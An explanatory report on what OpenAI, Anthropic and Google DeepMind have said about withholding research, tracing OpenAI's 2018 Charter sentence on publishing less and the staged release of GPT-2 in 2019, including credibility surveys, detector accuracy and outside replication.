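# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said about which research they withhold

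## What an AI lab can withhold, and what counts as a stated criterion

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, all publish research, and all have at some time said publicly that they hold some of it back or screen it first. Their statements run from the charter OpenAI issued in 2018 to December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and would not describe them. Other researchers cannot check or build on work they never see, but some published work could help someone do harm or help a rival. A publication criterion is a consideration that a lab names as counting for or against making a piece of research public. Some of the labs' statements contain a clear criterion, while others only appear to contain one.

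### The three labs

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit still controls that business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the company took a first step towards selling shares to the public in June 2026.

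Anthropic makes the Claude models. Members of its founding team earlier led the training of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text). In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic cites the need for safety research on the most advanced systems as a major reason it exists.

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging the Brain team of Google Research with DeepMind, a company launched in 2010 that Google had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis (2023) explained the merger to his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Koray Kavukcuoglu began running the lab in August 2026 and Hassabis became its chair, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

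### The layers of a result

To "publish a result" sounds like a single act. In AI it rarely is, because a result comes in layers and a lab can release some while it keeps the rest. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate matters. For a trained model, these are the layers that come up most:

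- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They do nothing alone, but anyone who also has the model's architecture can run or modify the model very cheaply, as the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out.
- Training code lets an outsider build the same kind of model from scratch, provided the outsider can find the data and pay for the computing.
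- The dataset is what the model learned from. The code that collects and cleans the data is a further item, and a lab can keep that too.
- Details of the method include the settings of the training run and the records of how it went. A technical paper may give all of this or almost none.
- The finding itself may be no more than a sentence: this technique works, or this system has a hole in it. Without any of the details it still tells other people where to dig.
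- Last comes the fact that the result exists. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts at the closed end of her scale a finished system that only a select group inside the company knows about.

A lab can release one layer of a model and keep the option of releasing others later, but it can't take back a layer once it is public. For GPT-3, OpenAI published a long paper in 2020 and let outsiders send text to the model over an online connection, but kept the weights on its own servers. Access to one layer can also reveal details of another. Solaiman records that outsiders used a public testing tool on that connection to work out how large the models behind it were. In another case, the company Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service first and release the weights afterwards, but someone leaked the weights within 12 days.

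Companies sometimes release code and weights but withhold the training data or the tests they used. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "the appearance of transparency without its substance". So a statement that a lab "published" or "withheld" something is of little use unless the reader knows which layers it covers.

### How open the field used to be

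People who complain that AI labs have become less open usually have in mind the 2010s, when machine-learning researchers routinely put their papers online for free, often as preprints before peer review. They shared their code less often. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the papers that reported experiments, only 13% in 2014 pointed to open code, and 29% offered neither open code nor an open dataset. Papers with both began to outnumber papers with neither around 2017, and by 2024, 64% had both and 4% had neither. The count is generous because a paper needed only to mention a link, whether or not the link worked or the code was complete. The field as a whole was therefore still becoming more open in 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI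 began to talk of publishing less.

These numbers are little help in judging what companies withhold, because they exclude papers that nobody submits. Coakley and colleagues found that papers with at least one industry author have been more fully documented than purely academic papers since 2018, after several years of being less fully documented. But the industry share of all papers has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. One explanation they offer but did not test is that companies now send conferences mainly the work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, published papers can become better documented while companies withhold more of their research.

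The trend toward openness may be over. *Position* (2026) found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences it studied. At two of them, CVPR and ICLR, the decline began in 2023. Of those two, Coakley and colleagues also covered only ICLR, where the two studies agree reasonably well. Their trend line for ICLR rose by almost five percentage points a year until 2021, then went flat.

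Labs began restricting models sooner than they began restricting papers. Solaiman charted prominent text, image and other generative systems from 2018 to 2022. Most were released openly until GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. After that, restrictions became more common, especially on large companies' larger models. Among the companies, OpenAI most often gave outsiders limited access, and Google and DeepMind most often released nothing that outsiders could use. Her list is not exhaustive, and the order of events does not prove that GPT-2 caused the change.

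### Reasons for withholding

The labs' explanations come down to three reasons, which call for different evidence.

A lab gives a misuse reason when it withholds research because someone could use it to do harm. Other fields have long experience with this problem, and Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* draws comparisons with biosecurity and cybersecurity. Research that could help attackers can also help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that which side gains more depends on such things as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge on their own. Software makers can often repair a flaw once someone announces it, so disclosure tends to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same about their own work, since no software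 update protects people from a convincing fake.

A lab has an acceleration reason for withholding research when publication would speed up AI progress as a whole and the lab thinks faster progress leaves too little time to make the systems safe. This reason can apply even if everyone who uses the research has good intentions. The lab has to show that others would move faster with the research than without it, which is hard when several companies are working on the same problems.

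The commercial reason for withholding research is that publishing it would help competitors. Of the three reasons, this is the easiest to believe and the one a lab with a public mission is least comfortable stating.

Acceleration and commercial reasons for withholding research often apply to the same paper. Suppose a lab discovers how to train a model for half the cost. Publishing the method would speed up the field and save rivals money, so an outsider who learns only that the lab kept quiet can't tell which reason it acted on. A misuse reason may also apply to the same material. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse together as grounds for withholding the parts of a system that would let others copy it. In other cases, one reason applies without another. Publishing an embarrassing weakness in a lab's own product could drive customers away but would hardly make anyone's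 next model more capable. A lab that withholds a method for making pathogens more dangerous may be giving up nothing it could sell.

Whether a lab withholds research also depends heavily on its type. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better or cheaper at tasks in general, and safety research aims to make them behave as intended or to test whether they do. A lab that withholds research to avoid speeding up AI progress will want to hold back capabilities research and publish safety research, but some work is both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. RLHF makes a model less likely to produce abuse and much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that people who work on AI safety often debate whether developing RLHF "really" was safety research,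 and answers that it was, partly because later safety techniques depended on it. A lab that sorts its papers by type has to make this judgement repeatedly, and it has a stake in the answer.

### What kind of statement a lab has made

A sentence on a lab's website about publishing research is often weaker than a policy, though it is easy to mistake for one.

OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. If it had gone on to publish everything, its prediction would have been wrong, but it would not have broken a commitment.

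In 2023, Anthropic stated a general rule for capabilities research: "We generally don't publish this kind of work". The rule covers a whole class of papers in advance, and anyone can check a later paper against it. Because "generally" allows exceptions, a single counterexample would not show that Anthropic had dropped the rule, though a long run of them would.

When a lab explains a single decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, its reasons tend to be detailed, but they commit the lab to less than they seem to. They explain why it held back one model on the evidence it had at the time, and it can treat the next model differently without contradicting itself. A reader can infer a general rule from one decision only by assuming that the lab would reason the same way again.

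A lab can describe who reviews research before release without stating its criteria for withholding it. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its members came from machine learning, ethics, security, policy and other fields. These details don't establish how often the committee stopped a paper, or whether it ever did.

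Journalists also report practices that a lab has not stated. In 2025, for example, the press reported that Google DeepMind had an embargo, a fixed delay before a finished paper may appear. Such reporting can be better evidence of what a lab does than anything on its website, but it is only as reliable as the reporters' sources. It also doesn't commit the lab to anything, so a lab that departs from a practice it never announced has not broken a promise.

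### Five questions for each case

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes what researchers should record when they withhold part of a safety study. He worries that an exception for dangerous information will otherwise become "a cover for selective opacity". A committee with at least one independent reviewer would sign a form covering who could misuse the material and how, how much harm is likely, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, how much to release, and when to review the decision. An incomplete form would be grounds for refusing the restriction. A public log entry would list the categories of material withheld, the date or condition for review, and the signatories' names, so that outsiders could contest the decision without seeing the material.

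It would be unfair to fault the labs for failing a standard that appeared eight years after their first statement. The form also suits misuse reasons best, because a lab that fears acceleration has no misuser to name, and fear of competitors doesn't involve a public harm that a lab could estimate. But a slightly looser version gives five questions that work for all three reasons.

1. What did the lab withhold? The answer should name layers. "The weights, but not the paper" is an answer, and "our most sensitive research" is not.
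2. For what reason? A lab may give several, and then it matters whether each would have been enough by itself.
3. Who decided? It could be a standing committee, the chief executive or the authors of the paper. It also matters whether anyone outside the company had a say, or at least a look.
4. On what evidence? For a misuse reason this might be a test in which people tried to do harm with the system, or the advice of outside experts. Quite often a lab offers only an argument about what could happen, which may be all that anyone has before a release.
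5. What would reverse the decision? A lab can set a date, or name a condition such as a working defence. Replication, where another group produces the same result on its own, can overtake the decision whatever the lab had planned, because a secret that others have found for themselves protects very little. If a lab names no condition at all, outsiders cannot tell a delay from a permanent refusal.

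## The OpenAI Charter's expectation of less publishing, 2018

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines Wiki. The Charter is a short list of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Only the last paragraph mentions publishing. In it, OpenAI commits to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", which at the time included "publishing most of our AI research". But OpenAI also says it expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share "safety, policy, and standards research".

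Nine days later Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, included the charter's full text in his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). The charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026 still had the same sentence about publishing, word for word.

### Reading the sentence closely

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing "most of our AI research", which implies that it was already withholding some. It doesn't say what it withheld or how it measured "most". A lab could write a paper about nearly every project, release the code for half of them and the weights for almost none, and still claim in good faith to publish most of its research.

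The Charter's "we expect" is weaker than the language around it. OpenAI introduces the whole list with "we commit to the following principles", and Clark told Congress that the Charter "commits our own organization to a set of principles". But in the paragraph on publishing, OpenAI commits only to providing public goods. In 2018 those goods included research papers, and OpenAI could later provide other kinds instead without breaking that commitment.

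The Charter does not define "safety and security concerns". Clark's testimony is the best guide to what OpenAI was worrying about that month, and it is mostly about misuse. He described deepfakes, which were then a new way to put a real person's face into a fake video, and a report that OpenAI had written with others on how attackers might use AI to improve their hacking or turn cleaning robots into bomb carriers. He thought the usual regimes for controlling dangerous technology would not work on AI, because it is software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers. He wanted developers to look at their own work as an attacker would and to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". Ease of repurposing is closer to a usable publication criterion than anything in the Charter, but Clark proposed it as a norm for the whole field, not as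 an explanation of the Charter's sentence about publishing.

Wanting to avoid speeding up AI development might also count as a safety concern. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development will become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A lab with that worry has some reason to withhold results that would help everyone go faster. But the remedy OpenAI gives is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. The Charter doesn't make clear whether OpenAI also meant to slow the race by publishing less.

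"Traditional publishing" presumably means what OpenAI was already doing. An undated "About" page, apparently older than the Charter, listed papers at the main machine-learning conferences, open-source software tools and blog posts. Because the Charter refers only to "traditional" publishing, OpenAI could publish fewer papers and still share research in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access to a model.

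The end of the sentence, on safety, policy and standards research, is also a forecast. OpenAI expects sharing this research to become more important but does not commit to doing more of it. Earlier in the Charter, OpenAI does commit itself to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community", meaning research on making AGI safe. Other labs can hardly adopt safety research they have not seen, so this seems to oblige OpenAI to share a good part of it. The commitment does not settle whether to share work that is both safety and capabilities research, such as RLHF.

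### Where the expectation came from

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first technology chief, and Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, had announced the organisation in *Introducing OpenAI* on 11 December 2015. They wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, in forms ranging from academic papers to code, and would share any patents it obtained with everyone. They linked this openness to OpenAI's nonprofit status, because without the need to earn a return it could aim at value for everyone. The announcement has no exception for dangerous research. It also does not promise to publish everything, since it encourages publication without requiring it, and the passage does not mention trained models or data.

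Three weeks later Sutskever was already describing an end to this openness. Someone had written to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair with Sam Altman, arguing that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and linking to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues on 2 January 2016, and Sutskever answered within the hour. A GitHub user, sdan (2024), transcribed the exchange after OpenAI released it.

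Sutskever summarised the essay's argument about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so quickly that people have no time to correct it. If that can happen, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a lab that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building AI. He explained that the company's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

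This is an unusual kind of misuse reason, because the danger comes more from a machine that nobody controls than from someone using AI as a weapon. In the email, Sutskever also tied secrecy to how close OpenAI was to building AI. That is hard to measure, but it would at least let people argue about whether the time for secrecy had come. In the Charter, OpenAI replaced this condition with "in the future".

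The email became public because Musk sued. His complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2024), called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI replied on 5 March 2024 with *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), quoting Sutskever's lines and Musk's answer, "Yup", as evidence that Musk had never thought the mission required open-sourcing AGI. OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself, and in the body of the post it ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, which does appear in the email it released.

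TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took the remark to mean that the company's openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes further than the email, in which Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for openness but didn't say it was the main one. He and Brockman had given another reason in the founding announcement, that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Still, the remark is awkward in a private email from an organisation that was attracting researchers with a public promise of openness.

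OpenAI's staff disclosed part of this publicly at the time. On Reddit that same January, a user asked what they would do if openness and safety conflicted, and Futurism collected their answers. Brockman replied that only the mission was fixed and "everything else is a tactic". He said OpenAI would put safety first in an irreconcilable conflict and would be open about any change of approach, unless that openness was itself unsafe. Sutskever said that if OpenAI ever discovered something that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result". Neither mentioned recruitment in those answers.

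### What OpenAI left out of the Charter

In the Charter, OpenAI doesn't specify what level of danger or kind of evidence would lead it to publish less, or what would lead it to publish more again. It is more specific about its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, giving "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. People could honestly disagree about the odds, but this gives outsiders a rough standard for judging whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

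The Charter also does not say who decides what to withhold. Earlier, in the Reddit answers, Sutskever had said that OpenAI would build an ethics committee, which for the moment consisted of Musk and Altman. OpenAI had also written on its "About" page that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The 2018 Charter mentions neither the committee nor the formal processes, though OpenAI may have had such a process internally.

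The Charter does not list the types of research that OpenAI expected to publish less about. OpenAI was then working on robots, language, safety and a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2, and nobody could have worked out from the Charter which of these it would publish less about first.

The Charter omits a commitment that OpenAI had made on its "About" page: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". OpenAI names only safety and security as reasons for secrecy in the Charter, which could imply that no other reason would justify it. But the omission could also leave room for commercial secrecy, particularly as OpenAI writes in the same document that it will need "to marshal substantial resources".

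On 31 January 2018, about ten weeks before the Charter appeared, a correspondent whose name OpenAI redacted wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. The writer argued that doing research in the open might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance at once and at scale. Musk forwarded the email to his fellow founders Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". He seems to have been mainly endorsing the writer's proposal that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and he left OpenAI in late February 2018, so the email does not prove that competition shaped the Charter. But Sutskever and Brockman had read a commercial argument for publishing less before OpenAI issued the Charter, which gave only safety and security as reasons. OpenAI named competition as a reason in 2023, in its report on GPT-4.

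### Warning or excuse

The Charter expects OpenAI to publish less but sets no test for what it may withhold, so the expectation can excuse almost any later secrecy. OpenAI could keep a cheaper training method to itself, citing safety, without contradicting the Charter. The Next Web (2020), writing about the journalist Karen Hao's investigation of OpenAI, compared the Charter to a religious text that people can twist. It also repeated her finding that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter. A manager can roughly judge whether someone has worked for broadly shared benefits, but it is much harder to see how an employee could adhere to a prediction that OpenAI will publish less.

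OpenAI's defenders can answer that it told people beforehand, whereas a lab that promises to publish and then stops has misled those who joined it, funded it or built on its work expecting more papers. OpenAI's founders said in January 2016 that openness was conditional. The Charter put this in writing ten months before OpenAI first relied on the sentence, in *Better language models and their implications*, the announcement of GPT-2. Brockman had promised to be open about changes of approach, and OpenAI did so on this point in the Charter.

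That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, as far as safety is concerned. It doesn't show that OpenAI was right to withhold any particular piece of research, since a company can give fair notice of a bad decision. It also covers only the reasons stated in the warning. A researcher who joined after reading that OpenAI would not keep information private for private benefit could learn from the Charter to expect more secrecy about dangerous work, but not about profitable work.

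OpenAI made a quieter change in its tax return for 2018, where it deleted the statement that "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". As a tax-exempt nonprofit, it has to describe its mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether the organisation is keeping to its purpose. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024, and the deleted statement appears in the first version. Readers of the Charter learned that OpenAI expected to publish less, but without the tax return they could suppose that it still wanted to share openly.

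Outsiders can partly test the Charter's forecast against OpenAI's record over several years, though this won't help them judge a single paper. OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. If it later published less safety research, or held papers back mainly to protect its products, its record would fit the forecast badly.

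In the spring of 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told a jury in Oakland, California, that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). Sarah Eddy, for the defendants, answered that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Molo argued that OpenAI's "founding charter" required it to open-source its technology. The 2018 Charter contains no such requirement, so he presumably meant the papers that set up the nonprofit in 2015.

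The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours of deliberation. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI ever had an obligation to be open, and the closing speeches are advocacy. The emails released because of the dispute are more useful than the verdict for tracing the history of the Charter's sentence on publishing.

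### The Charter and the principles of 2026

On 26 April 2026, shortly before that verdict, OpenAI issued a new statement of what guides it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention publishing research, even under democratization, where the subject might seem to belong. That principle is about giving everyone access to AI and ensuring that the labs don't make the key decisions about it alone. A company can give people access to a model without publishing how it works. Sutskever described a similar arrangement in 2016, in which everyone benefits from AI but the science can stay private.

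Altman does not mention the Charter either. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents as older and newer versions of the same thing, and OpenAI has partly treated them that way. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026), dated 3 June, describes the company's work as "guided by five core principles", and the five are Altman's. Yet three weeks later the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, where the company introduced it as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". Neither text states which one prevails.

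The 2018 expectation formally stands, but OpenAI has left it out of the document it now cites. The omission is in tension with Altman's promise under adaptability that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the publishing sentence is still a principle, its absence from the new list needs explaining, and if OpenAI has dropped it, the company has not said when, how or why.

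Looking back on OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights of GPT-2, Altman writes that the company was nervous about releasing them and that this was "a misplaced worry". He says the episode taught OpenAI to release systems step by step and learn from how people use them.

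## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

The worry that Altman now calls misplaced was about GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI reused the design of an earlier model, GPT, and scaled it up more than tenfold, to 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights).

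### The decision in February

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper about GPT-2, along with a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. Outsiders could therefore read what OpenAI had found and roughly how, but could not run the model that produced the samples in the announcement.

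OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, post abusive or fake material on social media, and send spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI thought language models would make it cheap enough to do at scale. OpenAI also said that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing down AI as a whole, but its stated reason for withholding the model was misuse, not the risk of speeding up AI.

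OpenAI quoted the sentence in its Charter about publishing less and said that GPT-2 might represent the "early beginnings" of the concerns it had predicted. It called its release decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model from the paper. It said that withholding the weights would limit which organisations could do this at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications. Since the aim was to delay replication, a delay of some months could count as a success even if replication was certain.

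Seven people signed the announcement, among them Sutskever, Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI. The next day, the language-model researcher Jeremy Howard described Brundage as heavily involved in the decision (Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*). Clark and two other signatories, Dario and Daniela Amodei, later helped to found Anthropic. OpenAI did not mention a review committee or name a condition for releasing the rest of GPT-2. It promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

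### Four models in nine months

In May, OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each one to study its properties and effects. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's original stance, but OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents February as the first stage of a plan. The February announcement mentions no later stages, which fits the magazine's account better.

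| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February | The smallest model (124 million parameters), the paper, code for producing text | The three larger models, the dataset, the training code |
| May | The 355 million model, sample texts from all four models, part of the dataset, a simple detector | The two largest models, except from partners |
| August | The 774 million model, a report, a template agreement for sharing models | The largest model, except from partners |
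| November | The 1.5 billion model, a stronger detector, an updated report | Most of the dataset |

OpenAI's earlier announcements give the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. These are the same models, with the parameters counted differently.

The partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI gave them access to the larger models for research into misuse, bias and detection. Solaiman and colleagues report that the standard agreement required a partner to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partners tested the full model before the public had it, but they had no vote on the release.

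*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers would then not need to fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering. There is also no agreed length for a stage. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that serious research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

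### The factors OpenAI listed in May

When OpenAI released the 355 million model, it named some of the factors it had considered. This is its fullest list of publication criteria.

- How easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model. If only an expert can get good results, fewer people can misuse the model.
- How much work a person still has to do. Someone who must read twenty drafts to find a good one can fake a news article, but can't cheaply flood a website with comments.
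- How likely other groups were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon. OpenAI gains less by waiting if a copy is about to appear.
- What people were already doing with the released models, together with experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not see.
- Proofs of concept, meaning demonstrations that a misuse is possible. OpenAI had made one by fine-tuning GPT-2, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review to order with a chosen star rating.
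- How strongly people wanted the models for beneficial purposes. By August programmers were using GPT-2 to complete their code, and the company Grammarly had tried it for correcting grammar.
- The views of experts and of people whom a release would affect.

OpenAI did not say how it weighed these factors against each other, or what level of any of them would have stopped a release. It said it was still uncertain about some of the factors. For the 355-million-parameter model, it relied mainly on its judgement that the model was much less dangerous than the full GPT-2 and that many groups could already train something as good.

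### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's writing. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their Foreign Affairs article, which Al Majalla reprinted, describes their first survey. They gave the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean ship, had it continue the story 20 times, and picked the three most convincing results. About 500 people then read either the real article or one of the three fakes. Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 58% to 72% for the fakes.

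When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it quoted the 72% figure and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. The figure is for the highest-scoring of three texts that people had already picked out of 20, and every fake opened with two paragraphs of genuine reporting. Kreps and McCain chose this method because a real propagandist could also write the opening and discard the failures. Their survey therefore measured what a person and GPT-2 could do together. It was also fairly small. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the journal version of this research, says 125 people read each text, so the 11-point gap between 72% and 83% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

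For a second survey that autumn, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, starting from one sentence of the same article, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

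OpenAI wrote in November that the last of these steps, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it "more inclined to release" the full model. Anyone had been able to download the model that scored 6.72 since August, so one that scored 6.91 would add little to what a propagandist could already do. The 0.19 difference in the survey was also too small to distinguish from chance.

This reasoning compares each model only with the one before it. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355 million parameter model to the full one, and 0.65 of that rise came with the 774 million model, which OpenAI had released in August, before it had these scores. If a lab moves in small enough steps, each one will add little. Kreps and McCain also expected the difference between the 774 million model and the full one to become statistically significant with more readers. Nineteen of the 200 people who read the full model's stories gave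 top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774 million model. That difference could also be due to chance, but a propagandist who publishes only the best stories would care more about the top scores than the average.

OpenAI also had ties to the research it cited. Brundage co-wrote the journal article, and OpenAI had given the researchers early access under a non-disclosure agreement (Kreps, McCain and Brundage).

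As a proof of concept, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings, and found that it quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of each.

### Whether software could catch it

Releasing GPT-2 would be less dangerous if websites could reliably detect its writing. In August OpenAI estimated that a detection system in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November it published a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low for the detector to work alone.

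A few percentage points matter this much because most of what people post is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million texts, of which 10,000 (1%) are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of them finds 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human texts (an assumed rate), it raises 49,500 false alarms. Only about one flagged text in six is synthetic, so the website would mostly be accusing innocent people. With 99.9% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the detector finds 9,990 synthetic texts and raises 990 false alarms, so about ten flags in eleven are correct.

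OpenAI's own tests were easier than this, because half the texts were synthetic. The texts were also fairly long, and Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy fell on short ones, which spammers and commenters mostly write. An attacker could also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on the Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors dropped to 76%.

The Middlebury researchers tried a detector that missed most of the fine-tuned GPT-2 text but almost never flagged a human author. Such a detector can still be useful. If it flags even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, they pointed out, experts have good reason to suspect the whole account. OpenAI likewise expected websites to rely on other clues, such as how fast an account posts.

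### Signs of misuse

OpenAI monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that it found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was misusing it. These people did not seem to understand the technology well, and their discussions had died down by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussions.

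This evidence about misuse is much better for amateurs than for professionals. OpenAI said it could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminal groups, which had the most resources and motivation to misuse the model. It also knew that several governments had experimented with language models. In August it said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to release the full model, but it could check these conditions only where misuse was visible.

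### How much time OpenAI bought

Howard estimated in February that an outsider could train a model like GPT-2 in a month on about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had meant to publish his version of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that it performed significantly worse than the original.

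Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size copy of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's August release. Neither had worked on language models before. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000 (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*). OpenAI had withheld its training code and dataset, so they adapted the code for Grover, a model that a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to generate and detect fake news, and collected web pages by the method described in OpenAI's paper.

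OpenAI had therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months. Between late August and November, anyone could download a very similar model while OpenAI still withheld its own. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy stopped being a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version.

Better communication between OpenAI and the groups trying to replicate GPT-2 might have made the delay more useful. OpenAI complained that it mostly could not find out how far those groups had got. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions.

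### Critics and defenders

According to Howard, many academics working on language thought OpenAI was keeping the model secret to generate hype. He disagreed that GPT-2 was unimportant, arguing that showing what is possible can matter more than a new technique. Nobody produced evidence of OpenAI's motive. But the publicity may have had a downside, since OpenAI reported that people on extremist forums had discussed misuse, possibly because of it.

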